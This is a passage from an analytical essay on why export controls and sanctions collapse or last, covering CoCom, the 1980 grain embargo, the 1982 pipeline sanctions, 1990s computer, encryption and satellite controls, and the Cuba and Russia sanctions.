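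They expect the present controls to weaken for the same reasons CoCom's did. Officials keep adding goods to the control list because civilian technology has military uses and politicians want to respond to each new crisis. A longer list costs allied firms more and is harder to enforce. Washington then threatens foreign companies, which angers their governments.

CoCom's own figures support only part of this account. Its list more than tripled between 1949 and 1952, then shrank by almost half and stayed fairly stable until at least 1976. Item counts are a crude measure, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole industry. Still, the allies' veto appears to have kept the list from growing steadily, and most of the expansion that Lind and Mastanduno describe began in Washington.

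A control on one kind of machine directly threatens only the sales of that machine. A country's total trade with the target matters mainly because the target can retaliate against other industries, as China has done by restricting minerals. An ally could therefore expect a narrow control on China to cost it little if it does not fear retaliation, and a great deal if it does.

There are fewer suppliers now, which is a reason to be less pessimistic than they are. They accept that the United States and its partners dominated the relevant technology in both periods. But firms in several countries could make the milling machines that Toshiba sold, whereas a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. With fewer suppliers, there are fewer governments that can abandon the controls and fewer firms to monitor.

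The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* judges the Cold War controls a success. Like Lind and Mastanduno, it says they were easier to maintain because the Soviet and Chinese economies had little trade with the West. It nevertheless calls for a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno advise against one because countries such as South Korea might refuse to join an organisation openly directed at China. Evidence from CoCom supports their caution about formal arrangements, since German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that it would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it.

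### The grain embargo, January 1980 to April 1981

On 4 January 1980, days after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union. He honoured a five-year agreement that obliged the United States to supply up to 8 million tons a year, but blocked the other 17 million tons it had offered for the year ending in September 1980, as well as soybeans and other animal feed. The Soviet Union needed the grain for its livestock after a very poor harvest.

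Eight days later American officials met the other large exporters. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the missing American grain, but would commit only to "traditional or historic levels" of sales. In practice these levels matched or exceeded those of any earlier year. Argentina refused to cooperate. According to the CIA's declassified assessment *USSR* (1981), every other major exporter sold more than it had expected before the embargo.

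| Seller | Expected sales (million tons) | Actual sales, October 1979 to September 1980 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 | −17.5 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 | +1.9 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| European Community | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.0 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.9 |
| Others, and diverted American grain | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.9 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 | −8.4 |

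The embargo effectively denied the Soviet Union about 23 per cent of the grain it wanted to import, if the expected 36 million tons is a fair measure of its demand. The effect on food was smaller because the Soviet Union drew down its stocks. The CIA estimated that grain fed to animals fell by 2 per cent, and meat production in 1980 was 3 per cent lower than in 1979.

Part of the damage came from transport. Ships could not load as much in Argentina's shallower ports, so moving the same amount of grain took about twice as many ships, and Soviet ports became congested. The CIA expected these ports, rather than the embargo, to be the main limit on imports in the second year. By then Canada and Australia also had a grievance, because the United States had signed a grain agreement with China after promising not to sell more grain to their traditional customers.

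*Grain Sales to Soviet Union* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, records that the Agriculture Department thought the embargo's effect minimal while the State Department thought it significant. The departments were measuring different years. Agriculture's began in July 1979, so it included large American shipments made before the embargo, while State's began in October. Each department's choice suited the interests it usually represented.

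To protect exporters and farmers, the government bought contracts for 14.4 million tons from the exporters for about $2.4 billion and resold them, mostly to the same firms, at a provisional loss of about $475 million, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain Sales Suspension* (1981). It then spent about $978 million on grain from farmers and local grain elevators, often above the market price. A third of the wheat it bought was of types the embargo had not affected.

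These payments did not win over the farm lobby. Ronald Reagan kept his campaign promise and lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981, three months after taking office. Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, so the lifting counts as erosion. Reagan made the promise before he had seen the CIA's findings, which is strong evidence that farmers' opposition mattered. But the findings also gave him a good reason to keep the promise. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted to retain the embargo as a warning to Moscow over Poland, which may explain the delay.

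Some supporters of the embargo argued at the time that Carter had made it too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981) blamed him for letting the 8 million tons through. Withholding that grain would have raised effective denial to about 46 per cent if no one had replaced it, but other exporters' sales make that unlikely.

Not all the customers came back when the embargo ended. In the first weeks afterwards, Soviet buyers ordered up to 700,000 more tonnes from Argentina, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Reagan’s grain decision still mystifies* (1981). Baking Business' *Considering the enduring legacy of an ill considered grain embargo* (2025) blames Carter's decision for the fall in the American share of world wheat exports from 40 per cent to 26 per cent over about ten years, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the embargo caused it. *Embargoes,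 Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture*, a study by the Agriculture Department's own Economic Research Service, attributes the farm crisis of the 1980s to recession, high interest rates and the value of the dollar. farmdoc daily (2018) suggests that the real harm may have come from repeated restrictions, since the United States had already restricted farm exports three times in the 1970s.

### The pipeline sanctions, December 1981 to November 1982

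The United States had tried to stop a Soviet pipeline once before. In November 1962 it persuaded NATO to ban sales of large steel pipe. It went through NATO rather than CoCom because Britain would have refused to agree to a ban in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the ban delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

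By 1981 West European countries had agreed to buy Siberian gas through a new pipeline, and their firms had contracts to supply the equipment. After Poland's communist government declared martial law that December, Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made equipment under American licences.

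European governments told their firms to ignore Reagan and fulfil their contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, usually his close ally, complained of job losses in Britain and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The United States punished several firms by cutting them off from American equipment. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions, saying that the allies had agreed to work on a common policy on Soviet trade, though France denied joining any such agreement. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

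American firms had already lost business. Caterpillar lost an order for pipelaying tractors, worth about $90 million, to its Japanese rival Komatsu. But American farmers could still sell to the Soviet Union, and in July 1982 Reagan extended the grain agreement for another year. Europeans noticed that he was asking them to give up contracts while protecting his own country's largest export to the same customer. Martin's argument that costly measures help a leading country win allies would predict their reaction.

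The quarrel is a useful test of Lind and Mastanduno's explanation because it involved the same allies and enemy as CoCom. European governments still accepted controls on military technology in 1982, so a shared fear of the Soviet Union was not enough to get them to support a wider ban. They had not agreed to the ban, they wanted the gas, and their firms stood to lose signed contracts.

### Laws that protected contracts and farm exports

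Congress responded to both embargoes by making similar ones harder to impose. A 1981 farm law required the government to compensate farmers if it singled out their products for an embargo. A law that took effect in January 1983 protected farm exports already under contract for delivery within 270 days, except in a war or national emergency. In 1985 Congress extended protection to other goods. The president could no longer use foreign policy controls to stop exports under existing contracts unless he certified that a breach of the peace seriously and directly threatened American strategic interests.

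These rules would have greatly weakened Carter's embargo. When he announced it, the Soviet Union had contracts for about 22 million tons of American wheat and corn, due for delivery by August. If the 270-day rule had applied and he had not declared an emergency, exporters could have shipped all 22 million tons, and he could have withheld only 3 million of the 25 million tons on offer.

The protection has limits. The United States Code's *Contract sanctity and producer embargo protection* states only that farm contracts "should not be abrogated" and that export limits "should" come only in a declared emergency, which is more advice than prohibition. The 1985 rule did not cover controls that a president imposed for national security or under emergency powers. Reagan used emergency powers that same year to embargo Nicaragua. The laws therefore made presidents choose a different legal basis more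 often than they prevented an embargo.

### The three cases compared

| | CoCom | Grain embargo | Pipeline sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 44 years | Nearly 16 months | Nearly 11 months |
| Allied support | Unanimous agreement on the list, with uneven enforcement | Promises of restraint from most exporters, which sold more anyway | Open defiance |
| Substitute suppliers | Few for the most advanced goods, apart from members that broke the rules | Several, led by Argentina | European and Japanese firms |
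| Who paid in the sending countries | High-technology firms in all member countries, with relief through exceptions | American taxpayers, farmers and exporters | Caterpillar and other American firms, and European firms that the United States punished |

The availability of substitute suppliers explains why the restrictions differed in effect better than it explains why they differed in duration. Other sellers could replace much of the grain and most of the pipeline equipment, so both embargoes soon caused losses and achieved little. But Reagan kept the pipeline sanctions until November 1982, even though European governments had largely restored the supply of equipment by that summer.

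How the losses were distributed also affected how long the restrictions lasted. CoCom spread them across many firms and countries, and a company with a valuable order could ask for an exception instead of campaigning against the whole system. Exceptions weakened the controls but probably made them last longer. Farmers had no similar way to get relief for individual sales, so they pushed to end the grain embargo altogether.

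CoCom also had a different aim from the grain embargo and the pipeline sanctions. Carter and Reagan were punishing particular acts, and their measures became harder to justify as the Soviet government showed no sign of reversing those acts. CoCom's members wanted to keep military technology from an enemy, and they had that reason for as long as the Soviet bloc remained a threat.

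## Case histories from the 1990s: computers, encryption and satellites

When CoCom dissolved in 1994, the United States and its allies lost their vetoes over each other's exports. In 1996, 33 countries agreed on a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which they draw up common lists of sensitive goods but each decides for itself what to license. American firms led the world in computers, software and communications satellites, and they campaigned for freer exports of all three. Between 1993 and 2002 officials raised the speed limit for computer exports nearly a thousandfold, and in January 2000 they freed most encryption. But after a scandal over launches in China, Congress tightened controls on satellites by putting them back on the munitions list, and for about 14 years the president had no power to remove them.

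### The computer thresholds

The rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was calculated from a machine's design and clock speed, so it measured the hardware's theoretical top speed, not how fast it would run a particular program. In early 2001 a desktop computer with a new 1.5 gigahertz Pentium 4 chip rated about 4,000 MTOPS, according to an auditor's testimony to the Senate (Westin 2001, *Export Controls*).

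From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy almost none. Most of the argument was about the third tier, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The table shows the fastest computer that American firms could sell to third-tier countries without a licence. The figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, and from the auditors.

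| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Comparable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1993 | 195 | 195 | A few supercomputers, nearly all American |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Still mostly single, stand-alone machines |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Machines that a Stanford study expected to be widespread by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Servers with eight and four Intel chips, due in 2000 |
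| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Well below what buyers could build by linking small computers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Still below what they could build that way |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Linked systems that the Pentagon expected by the end of the year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | A server with 32 Intel Itanium chips, which one company made |

Ordinary computers were also getting faster, so a higher limit was not necessarily a looser one. In October 1999 a fast Intel desktop chip rated 1,710 MTOPS, so the civilian limit equaled about seven such chips. By 2001 most new desktops rated between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS, so the limit of 190,000 equaled at least 32 of them. The limit had risen about 15-fold in two and a half years, while desktop speeds had risen about 3.5-fold at most, so the limit became more than four times looser relative to desktops.

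Buyers could also get around the limit by clustering, or linking many small computers to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, and concluded that controls on single machines had become ineffective. But experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically.

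The 1999 increase in the limits kept pace with the market, judged against these machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the new limits roughly matched the servers that Intel's customers would soon be selling. The eight-chip model would rate 12,251 MTOPS, just under the civilian limit of 12,300. The two increases in 2000 set limits above the performance of ordinary machines but below what a skilled buyer could assemble. The 2001 and 2002 increases freed machines from control that sensitive buyers could not yet easily match. The 1996 increase is harder to classify because the government had collected so little evidence about it.

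### The evidence behind the rises

Officials based the 1996 limits mainly on the Stanford study, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no data or analysis in the study to support this. The researchers were also supposed to assess how China and other countries could use the machines for weapons, but did not because the government had too little information. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how faster computers could help such countries design nuclear weapons, but officials did not use it in the decision.

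Under the new rules, exporters had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which is difficult in China because many state companies have ties to the army. Commerce issued 395 licences for these computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. In the first 21 months, firms shipped 77 of the computers to China without individual licences. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Chinese military research institute obtained another computer from a Hong Kong distributor of Sun Microsystems, and that computer went back to the United States in 1997.

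The auditors found little sign that, as computer companies argued, foreign rivals would take any sales the companies had to give up. Japanese firms were the only global competitors, and two of the three said they had sold nothing to the third tier. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, a companion report from the same month, American manufacturers themselves reported no sales lost there to foreign competitors.

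The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea, and that the relevant measure was how widely computers of any origin had spread. This is a reasonable way to judge what a determined buyer can get. But most of the computers were American, so each relaxation of the controls put more of them into circulation and made the next easier to justify.

The auditors made similar criticisms of the later increases. The law required an assessment of the danger to national security, but in 1999 the White House instead described the economic importance of the computer industry. In 2001 Westin testified that computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS could run all but four of the 194 military applications identified in a government study, and that the president's report to Congress had left this out.

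The 2002 rise in the computer export threshold began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The administration told Congress that servers of 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that when auditors called the companies, only Unisys was making them. Some of the others said there was no market for such powerful machines. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply, and officials explained that industry had made its case informally. Pentagon officials said they had based the threshold on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

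Foreign competition was an especially weak argument for this rise in the American limit. The other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so American firms could now sell some machines without a licence while their Japanese rivals still needed one. The European Union complained that Washington had not consulted it. Here the leading country was the first to depart from the common limit, whereas in the models of allied cooperation a weaker ally usually does so first. The other members agreed to the American level in December 2002.

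The administration's best defence of raising the limit was that the old one had blocked very few sales. In 2001 firms applied for 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and Commerce approved 15, including six for China. But raising the limit meant the government could no longer check the buyer and attach conditions when a sale no longer needed a licence.

Sales to China were also still small. In 2001 American firms exported $957.5 million worth of computers and parts there, between 3 and 4 per cent of their worldwide total. Industry representatives told Pentagon officials that China was the important market in the long term. They were lobbying to protect expected sales, which a calculation of current losses would leave out.

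### What Congress did in the defence law for 1998

Congress had tried to slow the rises in 1997, after the sales to nuclear weapons sites became known. The idea came from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that opposes the spread of such weapons. The House passed a licensing requirement and the Senate rejected it, both by large margins, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Computer companies and the White House fought the measure, and Vice President Al Gore lobbied members of Congress against it. President Clinton signed a compromise as part of the defence law in November 1997.

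McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the law as partly a response to the Cox Report on technology transfers to China, but the House created the Cox committee in 1998, after the law passed. The law required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce had to check every such machine after delivery.

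The president could raise the 2,000 level only after sending Congress a report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security, and then waiting 180 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that the "absurdity" of the provision would soon become obvious as computers got faster.

Before the notification law took effect, exporters were selling about two computers a week of the kind it would cover. Between February 1998 and September 2000 they sent in 3,764 notifications, or about 27 a week. Officials asked for licence applications in 204 of these cases, and 165 of them did not lead to a licence. The law thus held up or stopped about 4 per cent of the proposed sales, though some of the applications failed only because they were incomplete. Checks after delivery worked less well. China controlled the schedule of visits, and by January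 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 checks still to do.

Presidents raised the licensing limit twice between 1993 and when the law passed, then five times in the four years or so afterwards. Each time they sent Congress a report. Auditors repeatedly found that the reports did not meet the law's requirements, but the new limits took effect anyway. In October 2000 Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days. By March 2001 the notification level had risen to the licensing limit, so officials no longer routinely learned in advance of sales below that limit.

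The law had some effect. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending almost all controls on computer hardware, but he kept them because the statute required it. Some form of computer control was still in force in 2006, when President George W. Bush replaced MTOPS with a new measure and raised the notification level again (Bureau of Industry and Security, *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*, 2006).

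### Encryption: from 40 bits to any length

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions, but from 1992 companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits.

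A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so at the same speed he would have needed about 26 years to find one. Export restrictions therefore meant that American companies could offer most foreign customers only software that a student could break. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described a conflict between the government's need to intercept foreign communications and American businesses' need for secure products and foreign markets.

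In December 1996, a Clinton administration rule moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list and let firms export 56-bit products if they committed to developing "recoverable" encryption, according to the Federal Register's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Police with legal authority could obtain the key to a recoverable product from a third party. Foreign customers had little reason to want this, especially if the third party was in the United States.

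The administration retreated in stages. In September 1998 it allowed exports of encryption of any key length to banks in specified countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998). The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the administration also eased the rules that year for 56-bit products in general and for stronger ones going to insurers and subsidiaries of American firms. In January 2000 it allowed exports of any key length to private buyers everywhere except in seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. The Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) shows that the administration kept one safeguard, a technical review of each product before its first export.

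New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a long, coordinated campaign for this result by companies, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum. More than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have freed most encryption from export controls. According to Schneier's *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review*, Senator John McCain dropped his earlier opposition in 1999 and introduced a bill to free products of up to 64 bits and allow exports of stronger ones to many buyers.

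The courts added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government over the licensing rules. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the rules violated his right to free speech. That ruling still stood when the administration announced its new policy on 16 September, though the court later withdrew it to rehear the case. The ruling concerned source code, the form in which programmers write and share software, so it threatened the controls on finished commercial products less.

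Foreign supply was a stronger argument against export controls on encryption than it had been against those on computers. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, many of them strong enough to resist attack. Copying software costs almost nothing, and a foreign buyer could download it without going through customs. American firms lost sales because of the controls, which did not keep strong encryption from anyone who wanted it.

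This probably carried more weight than any other argument, because it answered the security case for the controls as well as the commercial one. In a news report on the September announcement, Chalmers quoted the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, as saying that the defence and intelligence agencies strongly supported the change and had written its first draft. That suggests the agencies had genuinely changed their judgement. But Hamre was defending a decision the government had already made, and the agencies may have preferred to write their own concession, with a review of each product, before Congress wrote one without that review.

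*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) attributes the new rules to a long struggle between industry and government, and says that industry saw them as a victory. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, which had an interest in the outcome. The two accounts are compatible. Foreign supply made the change acceptable to the agencies, and pressure from industry and Congress led them to accept it in 1999. The relaxation also survived the September 11 attacks (Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*).

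### Satellites: from waivers to a statute

American satellites went to China mainly to be launched, because Chinese rockets were cheap. American guards were supposed to watch the satellites until launch. The greater danger was that engineers might help with the rockets, because a rocket that puts a satellite into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile.

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton allowed these exports despite the sanctions of 1990 by issuing a waiver for each satellite project. In 1996 Clinton transferred the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department, which treated them as munitions, to the Commerce Department. Satellite makers had lobbied for the transfer, which the State Department had opposed.

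In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral crashed seconds after take-off and killed people in a nearby village. Before covering more launches, insurers wanted outside experts to review China's explanation of the crash. Loral led the review and sent its findings to China without a licence. Another American firm, Hughes, had shared its analysis of earlier Chinese launch failures.

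The affair became a scandal in 1998, when newspapers reported that Clinton had approved another Loral launch while the Justice Department was investigating the company. Loral's chairman was a leading donor to the Democratic Party, though investigators found no evidence that his donations had influenced the president. The House set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California. The committee's public report concluded in May 1999 that both companies had given China information that made its rockets more reliable and could help its missile programme. Scholars at Stanford criticised the report's evidence later that year. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003.

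In October 1998, before the report came out, Congress put satellites and their parts back on the munitions list, effective March 1999, and took away the president's power to remove them. The rule covered sales to allies as well as to China. A French company that put even one American part in a satellite needed the State Department's permission to sell it, so some European manufacturers designed satellites without American parts.

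Industry groups often said that the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Estimates based on manufacturing revenue show a smaller fall, from a little over 60 per cent to about 40 per cent. Customers ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a single contract could move the American share by around five percentage points, and the size of the fall depends heavily on which years are compared.

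The cause of the fall is also in dispute. Satellite makers blamed licensing delays and customers' fear of American rules. But the telecoms slump after 2000 also cut orders, European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors, and a weak euro made their products cheaper until about 2002. The clearest loss due to the law was in China, where operators bought French satellites without American parts and launched them on Chinese rockets. The law probably cost American firms substantial business elsewhere, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from the other causes.

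Congress relented after the Defense and State Departments advised that most commercial satellites could safely leave the munitions list. The defence law for 2013 let the president move them to the Commerce Department's list, which he did in 2014, but kept the ban on exporting them to China or launching them there.

### Why the satellite rule held

The Cox committee also investigated computers and found that Chinese buyers had evaded the controls, American officials had monitored them poorly, and China was linking slower machines together. It called for yearly assessments of the threat and lower limits if China refused proper inspections. Clinton raised the limits two months after the report came out. He could not have loosened the satellite controls the same way, because Congress had already taken that power from him.

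Both restrictions were in statute by then. The computer law followed a scandal over sales to nuclear weapons sites, and the satellite law followed one over American help with Chinese rockets. The president could change the control threshold for computers by sending Congress a report, even a poor one, but changing the satellite restriction required a new act of Congress, which the industry did not get until 2013.

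Congress could hardly have fixed the computer limit in law as it did the satellite controls. By 2001 many new desktops exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, so an unchanged limit would have covered computers sold in shops. The satellite law named a type of product, so faster technology could not make it obsolete. A performance threshold, like those in the later controls on AI chips, needs regular revision, and each revision gives exporters another chance to ask for a looser limit than technical progress requires.

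The cost to exporters may also help explain which rules Congress relaxed. Satellite makers could use European, Russian or American rockets, so the ban on Chinese launches alone cost them relatively little. Congress relaxed the rules on sales to allies, which had done them more damage.

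## Case histories of restrictions that lasted: Cuba, Russia and advanced lithography machines

The satellite controls lasted about 14 years because Congress had left the president no power to lift them. That is only one case, though, and explaining why restrictions collapse requires comparing those that collapsed with several that lasted. If exporters opposed both groups, their opposition alone does not explain why some collapsed.

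Three restrictions were still in force in December 2026 after years of commercial objections: the American embargo on Cuba, the European Union's sanctions on Russia, and the Dutch refusal to let China buy the most advanced machines for printing chips. These cases were chosen because they lasted, so they cannot show how often restrictions last, but they can rule out some explanations of why restrictions last.

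### Cuba: an embargo in statute

In 1960 Fidel Castro's government seized American-owned refineries, sugar mills and banks, and in February 1962 President John F. Kennedy banned nearly all trade with Cuba. For the next three decades a president could have lifted most of the embargo by order.

Congress took that power away in 1996. In February, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by an exile group from Miami, killing four people. President Clinton had opposed parts of a bill to tighten the embargo, but he signed it in March, eight months before an election. The resulting Helms-Burton Act keeps the embargo in force until the president certifies that a transition government holds power in Cuba. Martí Noticias' *Informe del Congreso analiza la presión de la administración Trump hacia Cuba*, a summary of a congressional research report of December 2026, lists the main conditions.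 No Castro may be in power, and the new government must have legalised political activity, freed all political prisoners and promised free elections within 18 months.

The Act still left regulators considerable discretion because it codified the Treasury's embargo regulations as they stood, including the Treasury's power to license exceptions. A president cannot end the embargo alone but can decide how much travel, banking and trade to allow.

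Farmers won the largest exemption from the Cuba embargo. Crop prices were low in the late 1990s, and farm groups wanted new customers. In 2000 Congress allowed sales of food and other farm goods to Cuba. Members from Florida obtained two conditions in return. American banks may not finance the sales, so Cuba has to pay in advance or borrow elsewhere, and regulators may not license tourist travel. American exports to Cuba reached about $710 million in 2008.

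Farm exporters have been trying to remove the financing rule ever since. *Cuba* (Sullivan, 2020) lists bills in both chambers to ease farm sales and one to lift the whole embargo. *Cuba* (Sullivan, 2022) records a spending bill that would have stopped the government from enforcing the financing rule. None of these became law. Once farmers could sell for cash, they probably had less reason to campaign against the embargo as a whole.

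In December 2014 Barack Obama and Raúl Castro surprised the world by announcing that they would restore diplomatic relations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-Cuba Relations*. Over the next two years the Treasury and Commerce Departments let American airlines fly scheduled routes to Cuba, cruise ships dock there and an American company manage a Havana hotel. Congress did not change any statutes, so tourism and most ordinary trade remained illegal.

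Donald Trump undid much of this by the same means. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cuba Sanctions*, the two departments rewrote their rules in November 2017, while the State Department published a list of Cuban companies with military ties that Americans had to avoid. In 2019 the administration stopped the cruises. Joe Biden eased policy again on 14 January 2025, and Trump reversed the change six days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Cuba Policy* (2025). In September 2026 the Treasury went further and abolished several long-standing permissions, according to The Legal 500's *OFAC Issues New Cuba Sanctions Program And Amends The CACR* (2026).

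The statute therefore stopped a sympathetic president from ending the embargo, but regulators could still loosen it in 2015 and tighten it in 2017. These reversals may have helped the embargo last, because cruise lines and hotel companies that lost their first investments have reason to be wary of making new ones, and firms with nothing invested in Cuba have less reason to lobby against the embargo.

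### Who defended the Cuba embargo

Olson argued that small groups organise better than large ones. This usually helps exporters, but in Cuba's case it helped supporters of the restriction. Cuban Americans were concentrated in Florida, which decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes, and many of them cared more about Cuba than about any other foreign policy issue. Farmers in other states wanted to trade with Cuba, but few would have changed their vote over it.

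The Los Angeles Times' *This is the chance for Congress to ease the brutal conditions* (2026) suggests that electoral concerns in Florida still affect Cuba policy. Democratic leaders put off a vote on limiting military action against Cuba until after the November 2026 elections, which the article attributes to fear of hurting their candidates in Florida. The article is an opinion piece in favour of easing the embargo, and its account of the leaders' motive is an inference.

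People whose property Cuba seized are a second group of defenders of the embargo. An American commission certified 5,913 of their claims, worth about $1.9 billion before interest. Title III of the Helms-Burton Act lets claimants sue companies that use the property. Every president suspended that right until Trump let it take effect in 2019. Claimants would lose the right to sue if Congress repealed the Act, which gives them the kind of interest that Dorussen and Mo expected sanctions to create.

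Repealing the embargo would also take considerable work. A February 2026 bill to end it would have to undo parts of several statutes passed since 1917, and the House referred the bill to six committees (GovInfo, *United States-Cuba Trade Act of 2026*, 2026). Klein and Rosen, in *U.S. Cuba Policy*, describe a rival bill that would keep Cuba on the list of state sponsors of terrorism until a transition government takes office.

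The US embargo on Cuba has lasted 64 years, but William LeoGrande, a Cuba specialist at American University, told Expansión (*En qué consiste el embargo de EU contra Cuba*, 2026) that it had met none of its declared political aims and had made daily life hard for Cuban families. The Cuban government put the cumulative cost at about $144 billion in 2021, though it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

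For most of the embargo, Cuba could buy from anyone except American firms. *US escalates economic campaign against Cuba and targets China-based suppliers* (Amiri, 2026) reports that Trump threatened tariffs in January 2026 on countries that supplied Cuba with oil, and that daily power cuts have since exceeded 24 hours. This pressure on other countries did more damage in months than the ban on American sales had done in years. Meanwhile, American firms sold Cuba $1.1 billion of goods in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Five Paths for Cuba After the US Midterms* (The Rio Times, 2026). That was more in nominal terms than they sold in all of 2008.

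### Russia: renewal by unanimous vote

The European Union imposed economic sanctions on Russia in July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. It expanded them greatly after the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and they now cover trade, finance, energy and dual-use technology. For most of the time since 2014, the sanctions would have lapsed every six months unless every member government agreed to renew them.

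In the earlier example of 27 governments deciding independently, a single renewal had a 76 per cent chance of passing. At that rate, the chance of 20 renewals in a row would be about 0.4 per cent (0.76²⁰ ≈ 0.004). The EU has renewed the sanctions more than 20 times, so the governments were not deciding independently. A country that ended the sanctions alone would anger 26 partners it depended on for money and for votes on other matters.

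In June 2026 EU leaders renewed the economic sanctions for longer than before, by 12 months to 31 July 2027, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*. Asset freezes and travel bans on about 2,600 people and organisations have been renewed separately, every six months. In December 2025 the EU had also removed the Russian central bank's frozen money from the renewal cycle, using an emergency clause that needs only a qualified majority. Both changes gave any one government fewer chances to threaten to block renewal.

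EU governments used their vetoes to get exemptions. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a ban on all Russian oil. Hungary has no coast and bought most of its crude through the Soviet-built Druzhba pipeline. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up the proposal for almost a month. The ban that passed covers only crude that arrives by sea, about two-thirds of what the EU had been importing from Russia. The EU called the pipeline exemption temporary but set no end date, and the June 2026 renewal still describes a ban on seaborne crude. The oil ban restricts imports, but bans on exports also require a unanimous vote.

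The bargaining has continued since Orbán left office. The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026) called the package of July 2026 "watered-down". Greece, which has a large merchant fleet, kept its shipowners' right to carry Russian liquefied gas from the Arctic. Portugal and France stopped a ban on Russian cod and Alaskan pollock. Adevărul's *UE a aprobat al 21-lea pachet de sancțiuni împotriva Rusiei* adds that the Greek exemption covers deliveries to countries outside the EU and that members will review it every year.

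These concessions went to particular national industries, as the lobbying explanation predicts. But most of them weakened proposed measures, and those already in force stayed in place. The EU also kept adding to them. On 16 November 2026 it added another 12 people and 101 organisations to its sanctions list (Council of the EU, *Ukraine*, 2026), and nine days later it restricted trade with 15 more Russian suppliers to the arms industry (Council of the EU, *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026).

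### Russia: American licences and waivers

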